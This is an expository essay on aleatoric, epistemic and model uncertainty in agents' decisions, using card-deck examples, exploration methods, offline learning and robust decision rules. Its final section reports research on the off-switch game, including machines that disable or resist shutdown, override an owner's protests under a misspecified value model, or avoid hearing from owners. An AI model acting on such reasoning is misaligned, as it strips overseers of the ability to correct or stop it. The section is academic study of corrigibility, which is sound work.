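The second card from deck B does not raise the player's payoff by itself. If it matches the first, the player names the same colour with more confidence. If it differs, the forecast returns to 50% and the first colour is still as good a choice as the other. Yet the second card lowers the epistemic uncertainty about the next draw from 0.143 to 0.115 bits on average. An agent can therefore learn something without improving its decision, because an observation has value only if it might change what the agent does. A third card can break a tie, so the payoff rises again. If the player has to buy cards one at a time, buying more than one makes sense only when they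 cost less than about €0.68 each.

Now suppose the bet itself costs €11. The player should refuse to bet on deck A, which pays €10 on average. For deck B, the player should ask to see a card first, and can then bet with an expected profit of €1.50. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action. Under that definition, the value of seeing a card is how much the player expects it to reduce uncertainty.

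### When the uncertainty is chance

An agent that faces only aleatoric uncertainty already has the best forecast it can get from its information, but it can still decide how much risk to take. For an agent that cares only about average winnings, a 50% chance of €20 is as good as a certain €10. Most people would take the certain €10. Economists call this preference *risk aversion* and represent it with a utility function that rises more slowly as winnings grow.

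Suppose a player's utility is the square root of the amount won. The €20 prize has a utility of 4.47, and a 50% chance of it has an expected utility of 2.24, the same as a certain €5. This player would sell the bet on deck A for anything over €5, and would do the same with the first bet on deck B, because expected utility depends only on the forecast. Risk aversion therefore does not explain why the people in Ellsberg's examples preferred the urn with known contents.

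The player can also reduce the risk by *hedging*, which means taking a second position that pays when the first one loses. If the dealer lets the player split the €20 prize into €10 on each colour, the player gets €10 whatever happens. Another way is to spread the risk over many draws. Twenty separate bets on deck A with a prize of €1 each still pay €10 on average, but the variance falls from 100 to 5, and the player with square-root utility would now want about €9.87 to give them up.

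Spreading bets works less well on deck B. Twenty €1 bets on black have a variance of 28.75, of which 3.75 is aleatoric and 25 epistemic. Chance averages out over the draws, but if the deck is mostly red, all twenty bets are on the less likely colour. Ten bets on each colour would remove the epistemic part and leave the 3.75. An insurer has the same problem when it sells thousands of policies priced with one model. Good and bad luck average out across households, but an error in the model affects every policy.

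Where a bad outcome is much worse than an average one, engineers leave a safety margin. Suppose a car's stopping distance on a certain road varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A margin of 3 metres above the average covers about 99.9% of stops. If the engineers know the spread but have to estimate the average from four test stops, they need about 3.35 metres to cover the same share of stops. After 100 test stops, they need 3.01 metres. More tests shrink the extra margin needed for not knowing the average, but they can't bring the total below 3 metres.

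An agent can also decline to act. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a classifier with a "reject option", an idea that goes back to 1970. The usual rule is to refuse when the chance of an error is greater than the harm of refusing divided by the harm of an error. If a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as a referral, the system should refer every patient for whom its chance of error exceeds 10%. This rule uses total uncertainty, but whether a referral helps depends on the kind of uncertainty. A specialist who sees the same test results can help if the system lacks knowledge, but not if those results don't determine the diagnosis.

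Repeating the same kind of observation won't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but a different kind might. Heiss and colleagues therefore suggest comparing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty before buying data, and collecting more labelled examples only if the epistemic part dominates. Otherwise, the money may be better spent on a new measurement of each example, if there is a plausible candidate. In the version of deck A where the backs may reveal the colours, observing one card is worth €6.40 to a player who uses the backs, because the next forecast is 82%, but nothing to a player who ignores them.

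### Acting in order to learn

In the examples so far, the player looks before betting. But often an agent can learn only by acting, as when a doctor tries a new treatment or a website shows a new page to some visitors. Suppose that in each round the player picks deck A or deck B, may bet only on black, and sees only the card from the chosen deck. Both decks pay €10 on average in the first round. A player who starts with deck A and stays with it because nothing has gone wrong will never find out whether deck B pays €15.

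Choosing an action partly for what it will reveal is called *exploration*, and choosing what looks best now is called *exploitation*. If deck A were 60% black, it would pay an average of €12 a round, and trying deck B in the first round would cost €2 in expected payoff. A black card would raise deck B's expected payoff to €12.50, while after a red card the player would go back to deck A. On average, the trial gains €0.25 in every later round, so it recovers the €2 after eight of them and isn't worthwhile with only three rounds left.

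Working out the best plan in this way becomes impossible when there are many options and many rounds. *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple substitute. With the original half-black deck A, it goes like this:

1. Pick a composition for deck B at random, using the current posterior probabilities. In the first round, "75% black" and "25% black" each have a 50% chance.
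2. Choose the deck that would pay more if that composition were the true one. This is deck B for "75% black" and deck A for "25% black".
3. Bet on black and look at the card.
4. If the card came from deck B, update the posterior by Bayes' rule. Then start the next round.

After one black card from deck B, the player chooses that deck 75% of the time, and after two, 90% of the time. If the early cards are red, the player chooses deck B less and less often. The amount of exploration therefore depends on the epistemic uncertainty, not on the noise in deck A. The method is simple, but it ignores how many rounds are left. After one red card, deck B's expected payoff is only €7.50, yet the player would still choose it a quarter of the time even in the last round, when learning is useless.

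*Active learning* applies the same idea to training data. People can label only some of a large pool of examples, so in theory the system should request labels for those with high epistemic uncertainty and avoid those that are just noisy. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) tested this on small photographs for which the researchers could calculate epistemic uncertainty exactly. With the same number of labels, choosing by epistemic uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by total entropy. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy midway through training. Real systems can only estimate epistemic uncertainty, so these results show how much they could gain by separating it perfectly from noise.

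*Decoupled PFNs* (2026) reports a similar advantage when the uncertainties are estimated. On five datasets where the task was to predict a number, a model trained to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty chose its examples by epistemic variance. It did consistently better than comparable models that chose theirs by total variance. In the paper's other experiments, the gains were smaller on smooth functions with little noise, where the two measures rank examples in nearly the same order.

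For classification, however, *probly* (2026) found that total uncertainty consistently beat epistemic uncertainty as a guide to which examples to label in tests on tabular data. The best results came from calibration methods that can represent only aleatoric uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 photographs, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, and the best strategy was margin sampling, which picks the examples whose two most likely labels have the closest probabilities.

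Noise alone does not explain the conflict, since total uncertainty's lead was larger on one of the tabular datasets than on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are mostly unambiguous. The *probly* researchers suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes and that labels from there are useful. This fits the deck calculation, in which the second card reduced the player's ignorance but could not improve the bet. When a classifier gives a label a 95% probability, more data may refine that figure but will seldom change the answer, while near the boundary a small correction can reverse it. Poor estimates may also have contributed to the conflict. De Jong and colleagues warn that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are so often correlated that such a comparison cannot show how well a method separates them.

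An agent can also ask someone who knows instead of collecting data. A friend who has seen deck B can save the player up to €5 but can't help with deck A. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes software agents that choose between asking the user and checking the facts according to the kind of uncertainty. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes a scheme that accepts a classifier's answer when aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are both low, sends the case for review when only aleatoric uncertainty is high, asks for more data when only epistemic uncertainty is high, and abstains when both are high. The classifier was least accurate on the cases where it abstained, as it should have been, and next least accurate on those that called for more data. The scores did separate two kinds of difficulty, but the classifier was more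 accurate on the cases sent for review than on those accepted, so a hospital that used this scheme to catch errors would have its staff check the cases less likely to contain them.

### The noisy TV problem

An agent that explores needs some signal of where it can learn. The simplest is surprise, where the agent predicts what will happen next and gets a larger reward the worse its prediction is. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in 1991. The reward draws the agent to unfamiliar places, because its predictions are bad where it has much to learn, but it also draws the agent to places where outcomes are random, because its predictions are bad there too.

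An agent rewarded for surprise can keep choosing observations that teach it nothing. Suppose its reward for each card is −log₂ p, the loss used earlier to compare forecasts. A card from deck A earns 1 bit on average, however many the agent has seen. A card from deck B also earns 1 bit at first, but only 0.811 bits on average once the agent knows the deck's composition. The agent will therefore end up drawing from deck A for ever, even though it has nothing to learn there. The standard illustration is a surprise-seeking agent that stays in front of a television showing random images.

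In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on surprise alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents never saw the score, yet in at least 70% of the Atari games they scored higher than an agent that acted at random. The researchers did not encounter the television problem in any of these games, so they set up a test of it in a nine-room maze, where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, but agents that also received a bonus for surprise typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

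Burda and colleagues reported that the television "drastically slows down learning", although some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently if they trained for long enough. They also pointed out that the television need not be truly random, because a predictable process will keep surprising an agent if its learning method is poor or its models are too simple.

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) rewards an agent for disagreement among models instead of surprise. The agent trains five models to predict the result of each action, each on a different random resample of its experience. The reward for an action is the variance of the five predictions. In an unfamiliar room, the models disagree because none has trained on enough examples. In front of a television, they also disagree at first, but with enough examples each learns to predict the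 average image, so the reward fades even though the predictions are still wrong.

In the same maze, an agent rewarded for disagreement did about as well as one rewarded for surprise when there was no television, and better when there was one. Pathak and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, which learned to touch unfamiliar objects in 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random movement and 1% for an agent rewarded for surprise. That comparison overstates the effect of disagreement, because the disagreement reward can be calculated before the robot moves, which let the researchers train the arm by a more efficient method that the surprise-driven agent could not use. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), an agent sought out disagreement within a *world model*, a learned simulation of its environment.

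The members of an ensemble can stop disagreeing while there is still more to learn. In Young's experiments, described in the previous section, ensembles came to agree on a 50% forecast even though a card from the right deck would have given them much more information. An agent that uses disagreement to decide where to look for information could dismiss such a case as noise.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly looked for a signal that takes less compute than an ensemble, which requires several models. Bhaskara and Wang estimate the noise and subtract it from the prediction error, much as DEUP does. They tested this in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which the agent could learn. Cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent could predict the learnable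 half.

| Reward for exploring | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| surprise | 7.11 |
| fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| none (random walk) | 2.35 |
| surprise minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| surprise minus true noise | 1.74 |

An agent that guessed "half black" for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought surprise had learned essentially nothing. Within a few thousand steps it was spending all its time among the random patterns. The agent that subtracted the noise spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for the random walk. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty clearly changed what the agent did. However, the grid is very simple, with no obstacles to slow a random walk, and Bhaskara and Wang did not test an ensemble.

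In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward an agent for learning progress, which is how much its latest training has reduced its prediction error. One of their tests used a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and displayed random readings. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited.

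| Reward for exploring | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| surprise | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress was the method least harmed by noise. It explored slightly more than disagreement in the noisy version, but this lead may be due to chance, since each method had only five runs and the results varied widely. Without noise, disagreement explored considerably more. An engineer choosing between them would therefore want to know how much noise to expect. Hou and colleagues describe robust exploration as an open problem.

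Rewarding a fall in error worked well for Hou and colleagues but did worse than a random walk in Bhaskara and Wang's paper. The likely reason is that the version in Bhaskara and Wang's table compares the error on a single observation before and after one training step, which is a very noisy measure of progress. Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict the earlier model's average error. They prove that without this averaging, the reward can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

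The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters less where noise is the same everywhere. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that constant noise adds the same amount to the uncertainty of every place, so the places that look most uncertain are still mostly those the agent knows least about. When the noise varies, a place can look uncertain because it is noisy or because the agent knows little about it, but expected information gain still identifies what the agent can learn. An agent can also explore noisy environments without explicitly separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) learns which states tend to follow one another, and it visited every part of a large grid despite a region of television noise.

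### When looking costs too much

An agent can never expect to do worse by having free information, because it can ignore it. In practice, getting information usually takes money or time. A card from deck B that costs €3 is not worth buying for one bet, and a card that arrives after the bet has closed is worthless. Similarly, an automated car with one second left to brake should slow down, even though a few more sensor readings would identify what is ahead.

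Gathering information may also be dangerous. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put simulated agents in a grid with patches of lava, which killed them, and ice, on which they slid at random. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most places, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict its slides and slipped into the lava. In principle, information gain should not reward pure chance, but the agent's estimate of it treated the random slides as something experience could make predictable. An agent rewarded only for control over its surroundings never left the starting area. Adding the two rewards gave more discoveries per death than information gain alone, though the improvement was smaller for an agent that had to learn its model of the world from images.

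Sometimes an agent cannot explore. In *offline learning*, it has to learn how to act from a fixed set of records, such as what doctors prescribed and how their patients fared. The main danger is that the agent will prefer an action that looks better in the records than it really is. Suppose the records contain four draws from each of 20 decks, and half the cards in every deck are black. There is a 72% chance that at least one deck shows four black cards out of four. An agent that assumes the draws reflect the whole deck will bet on that deck and expect €20 a time, when the true average is €10. An agent that could explore would soon find the mistake, but an offline agent cannot correct it before acting.

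A common remedy is to make the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar actions:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the uncertainty about taking action a in situation s, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), u(s, a) is typically the largest standard deviation across ensemble members. For a bet on black from deck B, the predicted reward is €10 and the standard deviation between the two models is €5. With λ = 1, the adjusted reward is €5, while deck A's stays at €10 because the models agree on it. The cautious agent therefore chooses deck A. An agent that can explore safely would add the €5 instead of subtracting it, and would choose deck B. Epistemic uncertainty is thus a reason to try an action when mistakes do little harm and the agent can learn from them, and a reason to avoid it otherwise.

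Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty causes problems here too. A single bet on black has a total standard deviation of €10 with either deck, so a penalty on total uncertainty would treat the decks alike and steer the agent away from actions that are noisy but well understood. *TRIAGE* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods for controlling robots, which usually respond to any uncertainty by slowing the robot or penalising its reward, whether the cause is a corrupted sensor reading or a wrong prediction of how objects will move. *TRIAGE* gives each cause its own correction.

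The penalty is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty. If several models learned from resamples of the four black cards, all of them would predict black every time. Because they would never disagree, a penalty based on their disagreement would be zero for the bet that most needed one. A penalty based on how few draws the records contain would do better in this case. Some methods set a limit instead of a penalty. *World Models* describes one in which the agent maximises its reward subject to a cap on the estimated probability of breaking a safety rule.

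Choosing λ is difficult too. If it is very high, the agent will do little except copy what the doctors in the records usually did. If it is very low, the agent may choose a treatment that looks good only because few patients received it. The records can't fully determine the right value, because they contain few results for the treatments on which a bold agent and a cautious one would disagree.

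## How should an agent choose when its models may all be wrong?

Suppose an agent believes a deck is 75% black and can either bet on black for a €20 prize or take a sure €12. According to its model, the bet pays €15 on average, so it should bet. But if this is deck C and half the cards are black, the bet pays only €10 on average, and the agent would do better to take the €12. The agent can't detect this error from its model, so any caution has to come from the rule it uses to choose based on its beliefs.

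### Averages, worst cases and penalties

The usual Bayesian rule averages an option's expected payoff over the agent's models, weighted by how likely the agent considers each one. If a bet pays €20 on black, and the agent considers a 25% chance of black and a 75% chance equally likely, it values the bet at €10, the average of €5 and €15. Once it puts nearly all its weight on 75%, it values the bet at about €15.

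A more cautious agent judges each option by the model under which that option does worst. Abraham Wald built a theory of statistical decisions on this idea in 1950, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a similar rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. With the same two models, a bet on black is worth €5, because the deck may be 25% black, and a bet on red is also worth €5. A bet on deck A is worth €10, so the cautious player prefers deck A whichever colour is on offer. Ellsberg described this pattern, which no single forecast can produce.

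In Gilboa and Schmeidler's version, as Formenti explains, the agent still uses ordinary probabilities, but a set of them instead of one. A player who gives "75% black" a weight between 40% and 60% has forecasts from 45% to 55% for black, and values a bet on either colour at €9.

The worst-case rule does not take into account how well each model fits the data. Three black cards in a row make the odds 27 to 1 against the 25% model, yet the agent still values the bet on black at €5 until it strikes that model off its list. An agent using the rule also trusts its list completely. If the only model on the list is "75% black", that model is also the worst case, so the agent values the bet at €15, as before. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call such an agent "misspecification neutral", because it always follows its models when they agree about which of two options is better.

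Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a rule for agents that do not trust the list. The value of an option f is

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

- Q is the set of models that the agent has some reason to take seriously, such as the climate models available to a government, and q is one of them.
- p is any assignment of probabilities to the outcomes, whether or not a theory supports it.
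- E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of the option if p were correct.
- c(p, q) is a penalty for the distance between p and q. It is zero only when the two are the same, and the inner minimum takes the model closest to p.

The outer minimum is then the lowest value of this sum over all p. Without the penalty, that value would always come from the p under which the option does worst. The penalty makes the sum so large for a p far from every model that such a p doesn't affect the result, but a p close to one of the models can still lower the option's value.

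In the version that is easiest to calculate, which Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed, the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. This is the distance in Berk's theorem, here with natural logarithms instead of bits. The penalty weight λ sets how much the agent trusts its models. A large λ makes departures from them expensive, and an infinite λ gives the worst-case rule within the list. The agent does not need to search through every p, because the rule reduces to a formula that uses only its own models:

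V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ ln E_q[e^(−u(f)/λ)]

### The bet or the sure €12

In this example, the player values money in proportion to its amount, and the only model is "75% black". For each chance of black, the table adds the bet's expected payoff to the penalty for that chance, to find the lowest sum.

| Chance of black | Expected payoff | Sum with λ = 20 | Sum with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
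| 75% | €15.00 | €15.00 | €15.00 |
| 52% | €10.40 | €12.85 | €11.63 |
| 29% | €5.80 | €15.11 | €10.46 |
| 10% | €2.00 | €21.03 | €11.51 |

With a weight of 20, the lowest sum is €12.85, which occurs when the chance of black is about 52%, so the agent bets. With a weight of 10, the lowest sum is €10.46, at a chance of about 29%, so the agent takes the €12. In the second case, the agent's best guess is still that black has a 75% chance, but it acts as if the chance were 29% because that value makes the bet worst once the penalty is included.

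Both agents continue to use the model. With a weight of 10, a €20 bet on red is worth only €2.44, so an agent that had to name a colour would still name black. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, for a large family of penalties, if every model gives event A at least as high a probability as event B, the agent never prefers a bet on B to a bet on A with the same prize. Fear of a wrong model therefore changes how much the agent would pay for the bet, but not which colour it names.

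With a single model, the formula also describes an ordinary agent that trusts its model but dislikes risk, and whose utility for winning x euros is −e^(−x/λ). An observer who saw only that the agent chose the €12 couldn't tell whether it doubted its model or disliked risk.

The case for the rule rests on axioms about two rankings of the options. One ranking contains only the comparisons that the agent could defend to other people, and may leave some pairs unranked. The other determines what the agent does, so it has to rank every pair. An axiom of caution connects the two rankings by requiring the agent to take a sure option unless it can defend choosing an uncertain one instead. Suppose an agent with a weight of 20 considers both compositions and can have €5 for certain. After the penalty, the bet on black is worth €12.85 under the 75% model but €3.44 under the 25% model. Because the bet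 is worth more than €5 under only one of the models, the agent can't defend choosing it and takes the €5.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that without this axiom, the agent can combine the models' values in less extreme ways. It might average the two values, which gives €8.15 with equal weights, and bet. This Bayesian agent still doubts each model but does not assume that the worst one is right.

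| Value of a €20 bet on black | One model (75%) | Two models (25% and 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| average over models | €15.00 | €10.00 |
| worst case within the list | €15.00 | €5.00 |
| penalised rule, λ = 20 | €12.85 | €3.44 |
| penalised rule, λ = 10 | €10.46 | €2.44 |
| average of penalised values, λ = 20 | €12.85 | €8.15 |

### Who sets the weight?

The agent takes the bet if the weight λ is above about 14.75, takes the €12 if it is below, and is indifferent at that value. The axioms do not determine λ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat it as a measure of the agent's fear of misspecification, so two agents with the same models and the same data can choose differently without either making a mistake.

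Data can at least limit the choice of weight. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, suggest a weight at which the available data could hardly distinguish the worst-case probabilities from the model's. Suppose the agent has seen 20 cards, 15 of them black. A deck that is 52% black, the worst case at a weight of 20, would give at least that many about 3% of the time. A deck that is 29% black, the worst case at a weight of 10, would do so about three times in 100,000. The higher weight therefore protects against an error that the data have not quite ruled out, and the lower weight against one that they practically have. An agent could still defend the lower weight if it feared that the dealer was about to switch decks, since past draws would give little evidence about that.

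The weight also has to suit the stakes. At a weight of 10, the bet on black is never worth more than €13.86, however large the prize, because that is the penalty for assuming that the deck has no black cards (10 × ln 4). The agent would take a sure €14 over a 75% chance of a million euros. Raising the weight in line with the prize avoids this absurd result, but someone then has to decide how fast to raise it. Hansen and Marinacci warn more generally that if an agent allows for too many ways in which its model could be wrong, the analysis may be little help in making the decision.

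Even with a moderate penalty weight, a cautious agent can lose money on average. If the deck is 75% black, the agent that takes the €12 gives up an average of €3 each time. If the deck is half black, it gains an average of €2. If these are the only two possibilities, taking the money is better on average when the chance of a half-black deck is above 60%. A Bayesian would say that an agent who takes the €12 should be willing to state that chance, and that a penalty weight is only a way to avoid doing so.

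### Can the agent keep some probability for "something else"?

A Bayesian agent can instead reserve part of its belief for models it has not thought of. Suppose it gives 90% to "75% black" and 10% to "something else". It has no prediction for the bet under "something else", but it knows the payoff must be between €0 and €20, so the bet's expected value is between €13.50 and €15.50. Both limits are above €12, so the agent bets. If it reserved more than 20%, the lower limit would fall below €12 and the decision would depend on what "something else" turned out to be.

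The reserve therefore helps with a single decision, but the agent must specify what "something else" predicts before it can update the reserve with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the reserve stands for the hypothesis that every share of black cards from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The earlier run of 54 black and 46 red cards is about 3,700 times more likely under this hypothesis than under "75% black", so the reserve's weight rises from 10% to 99.8%. The forecast for black falls to 54%, the bet is worth €10.79, and the agent takes the €12. Before the first card, the agent values the bet at €14.50, which is still more than €12, so the reserve costs it almost nothing if the deck really is 75% black.

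This reply is strong when data arrive before much is at stake. It is weaker for a single important decision with no record to learn from, because the result then depends on the 10% and on the content the agent chose. Formenti cites an argument by Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler that any particular prior is arbitrary to the extent that no frequencies or real symmetry support it. It may then be more rational to admit that the information does not single out one prior. The reserve also covers only the possibilities the agent included.

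The penalised rule is better in this respect, because p can be any assignment of probabilities and the agent does not have to describe how its model might be wrong. But the axioms of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any p that gives a positive probability to an event that the agent's model rules out. Suppose the deck might contain a joker, on which every bet loses, and the model gives jokers a probability of zero. The agent then ignores jokers at every finite weight. Dropping one of the axioms can fix this by allowing a finite penalty. However, neither the penalised rule nor the Bayesian reserve protects against an outcome that is missing from the list of outcomes altogether, such as a dealer who refuses to pay, because both require the agent to know what could happen, though not how likely it is.

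### Monitoring, wider models and a fallback

An agent that cannot describe its possible errors in advance can still watch for signs of them. Suppose it bets according to the 75% model but keeps a 50% model for comparison, and stops betting once the cards drawn are 100 times as likely under the 50% model as under the 75% model. On a half-black deck, this takes about 32 cards. Each bet earns €2 less on average than taking the €12, so the delay costs about €64. If the deck really is 75% black, the chance that the agent ever stops betting is at most 1%, however long it plays. Lowering the threshold to 10 would halve the delay but raise the maximum chance of stopping by mistake to 10%.

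Such a monitor needs feedback. If the dealer draws a card only when the agent bets, an agent that always takes the €12 will never see a card. It could refuse a good bet for ever and never find out that it was too cautious. Game theorists call a similar situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and the results never contradict those beliefs, even if the beliefs are false.

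Formenti extends this idea to players who fear that none of their conjectures about the others is right. They repeatedly play the same game against members of a large population and see only part of what their opponents do. More informative feedback leaves fewer equilibria, the combinations of actions that can persist, much as showing the agent a card after every round would let it test its model. But the set of equilibria changes predictably with the players' aversion to uncertainty only under additional assumptions, including that players can observe their own payoffs.

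An agent can also respond by adding models. In an earlier version of their paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that if the penalty stays the same, a larger set of models can never make a decision more valuable to the agent, because it has more unfavourable cases to guard against. With a weight of 5, the bet on black is worth €6.66 with only the 75% model and €3.37 if the agent adds a 50% model. But they also note that an agent with a richer set of models may have less reason to fear that all of them are wrong, and could raise the weight. At a weight of 50, the bet is worth €9.01 with both models. Whether adding a model helps therefore depends on how much it reduces the agent's doubt about its models.

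The agent also needs something to do when the alarm goes off. The sure €12 is an ideal fallback, because its value does not depend on the composition of the deck. The value of a real fallback usually does depend on the circumstances. An automated car that stops whenever its predictions fail is safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway, and a trading system that sells everything may lose money. Engineers have to choose in advance a fallback that still works if the model is wrong.

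### Training an agent to be careful with the unfamiliar

A programmer can give an agent a cautious rule for unfamiliar situations, or the agent can learn from experience how to treat them. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) starts from *meta-learning*, in which an agent with a memory trains on many related tasks. Earlier research had found that such an agent ends up behaving like one that follows Bayes' rule and maximises its expected payoff. It therefore treats an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the odds.

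The researchers used pairs of urns with ten marbles each. A green marble paid 1, a red one cost 1 and a white one paid nothing. In training, one urn held marbles of a single colour and the other a random mixture. The method has three stages:

1. Twenty agents learn separately to choose between urns with red, green and white marbles.
2. A top-level agent learns to choose as well, but sees only the average of the twenty agents' estimates for each urn and how widely they vary. Its training includes blue marbles, which the twenty have never met. These have a fixed payoff, which the researchers set at −1, 0, 1 or 2.
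3. In the test, yellow marbles appear, which neither the twenty nor the top-level agent has met, and the other urn holds only white marbles.

The more yellow marbles an urn held, the more the twenty estimates varied, so their disagreement indicated how unfamiliar the urn was. The top-level agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had lost it money in the past, and sought them out if blue marbles had earned it money. The researchers tested five trained agents on all 66 possible mixtures, with 100 arrangements of each.

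They repeated the experiment in a simulated room where an agent walked around collecting marbles, with grey as the new colour. Over 200 random layouts, agents whose past experience with unfamiliar things had been good picked up more grey marbles than agents whose experience had been bad. The cautious agents also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green marbles, because they had to walk around more obstacles.

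Grau-Moya and colleagues call the second kind of situation "ambiguity", but they suspect it involves a set of hypotheses that may be incomplete, which is closer to model uncertainty as defined here. The experiments show that an agent can learn a general attitude to the unfamiliar and apply it to something new, but not that the attitude will be right. Nothing about a yellow marble indicates whether its reward will be like a blue one's, so the agent's caution is appropriate only if new things resemble the new things it met earlier. Disagreement among the twenty would give no warning about deck C, and neither would the novelty detection described earlier.

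The top-level agent could learn a fixed fallback, such as standing still, instead of relying on the estimates of the twenty. To learn a fallback that suits the situation, it would have to see the urns as well as the estimates. The researchers warn that it might then learn to ignore the disagreement between the estimates, and so be unable to handle anything really new. They leave this problem to future work.

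### Leaving the decision to a person

The remaining option is to let a person decide. This works only if the machine lets them and they are ready, which the operator in Tempe was not. A machine that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine that is uncertain about what people want can have a reason not to disable its off switch.

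Suppose a machine can buy a bet for its owner but does not know whether she likes to gamble. The purchase is worth 6 to her if she does, which the machine considers 60% likely, and −4 if she does not. Buying at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. The machine can also announce its plan and wait. If she knows what she wants, she will allow the purchase when it is worth 6 and switch the machine off when it is worth −4, so waiting has an expected value of 3.6. In general, if U is the value of the action to the person,

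E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. The difference between the two sides is the value of information from the previous section, with the person's decision as the observation.

The result changes if the owner makes mistakes. If she presses the wrong button with probability e, waiting is worth 3.6 − 5.2e, and the machine should wait only if e is below 31%. A machine that is 95% sure she likes gambling should wait only if e is below 3.4%. So the more confident the machine is about her preferences, the more reliable she has to be before it will defer to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any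 beliefs and any pattern of human error.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what she wants and acts on it can do better than one that follows her literal orders. But the robot does worse when it has the wrong model of what she cares about or of how rational she is. The paper concludes that robots might decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience.

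*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes scenarios in which a programmer's error in the machine's set of possible human values removes its reason to defer altogether. In the gambling example, suppose the programmer included only owners to whom the bet is worth 6 or 3. When the real owner, who hates gambling, reaches for the switch, the machine can interpret this only as a mistake. It therefore buys the bet, however often the owner protests, because the owner benefits in all of its models.

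The penalised rule does not help this machine, because an outcome that every model rules out carries an infinite penalty. It can help a machine that is merely overconfident. Suppose the machine assigns a 99% chance to the purchase being worth 6 and a 1% chance to it being worth −4, and that the owner makes a mistake 5% of the time. By expected value, buying at once is worth 5.90 and waiting 5.64, so the machine should buy. With a penalty weight of 2, buying is worth 4.19 and waiting 4.42, so the machine waits. The rule favours waiting here because it counts possible model error against buying, the option that relies most on the model.

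Cautious rules can also have the opposite effect. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that the off-switch argument assumes a machine that values learning, and some agents do not. Unlike an agent that maximises expected utility, a worst-case agent can expect to lose by hearing free information. Suppose it is about to make a bet worth €10 on the colour of a card from deck A, when someone who has drawn a card from deck B offers to say whether the two colours match. If they match, the chance that the card from deck A is black equals the share of black cards in deck B, which is either 25% or 75%. A bet on either colour is then worth only €5 in the worst case, and the same is true if the colours differ. An agent that updates each model separately would therefore pay not to be told. A machine with such a rule might avoid hearing from its owner for the same reason. Neth adds that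 even a machine that values learning may not be certain that it will learn what people prefer.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. They find that the machine may then serve even a perfectly rational person best by sometimes preventing her from switching it off, since she might stop something she would have allowed had she seen what it saw. Letting the two communicate never makes the best achievable result worse, but limited communication can make the machine defer to her less often. The benefit of preventing a shutdown depends on the machine being right about what it saw and what she wants, and she has no way to check either.

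Carey proposes that a machine should obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified component works correctly, even if the machine's prior or model of human values is wrong. Carey also explains why simple attempts to build this into a machine that learns values run into difficulties.

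## How do the three kinds appear in language models and agents?

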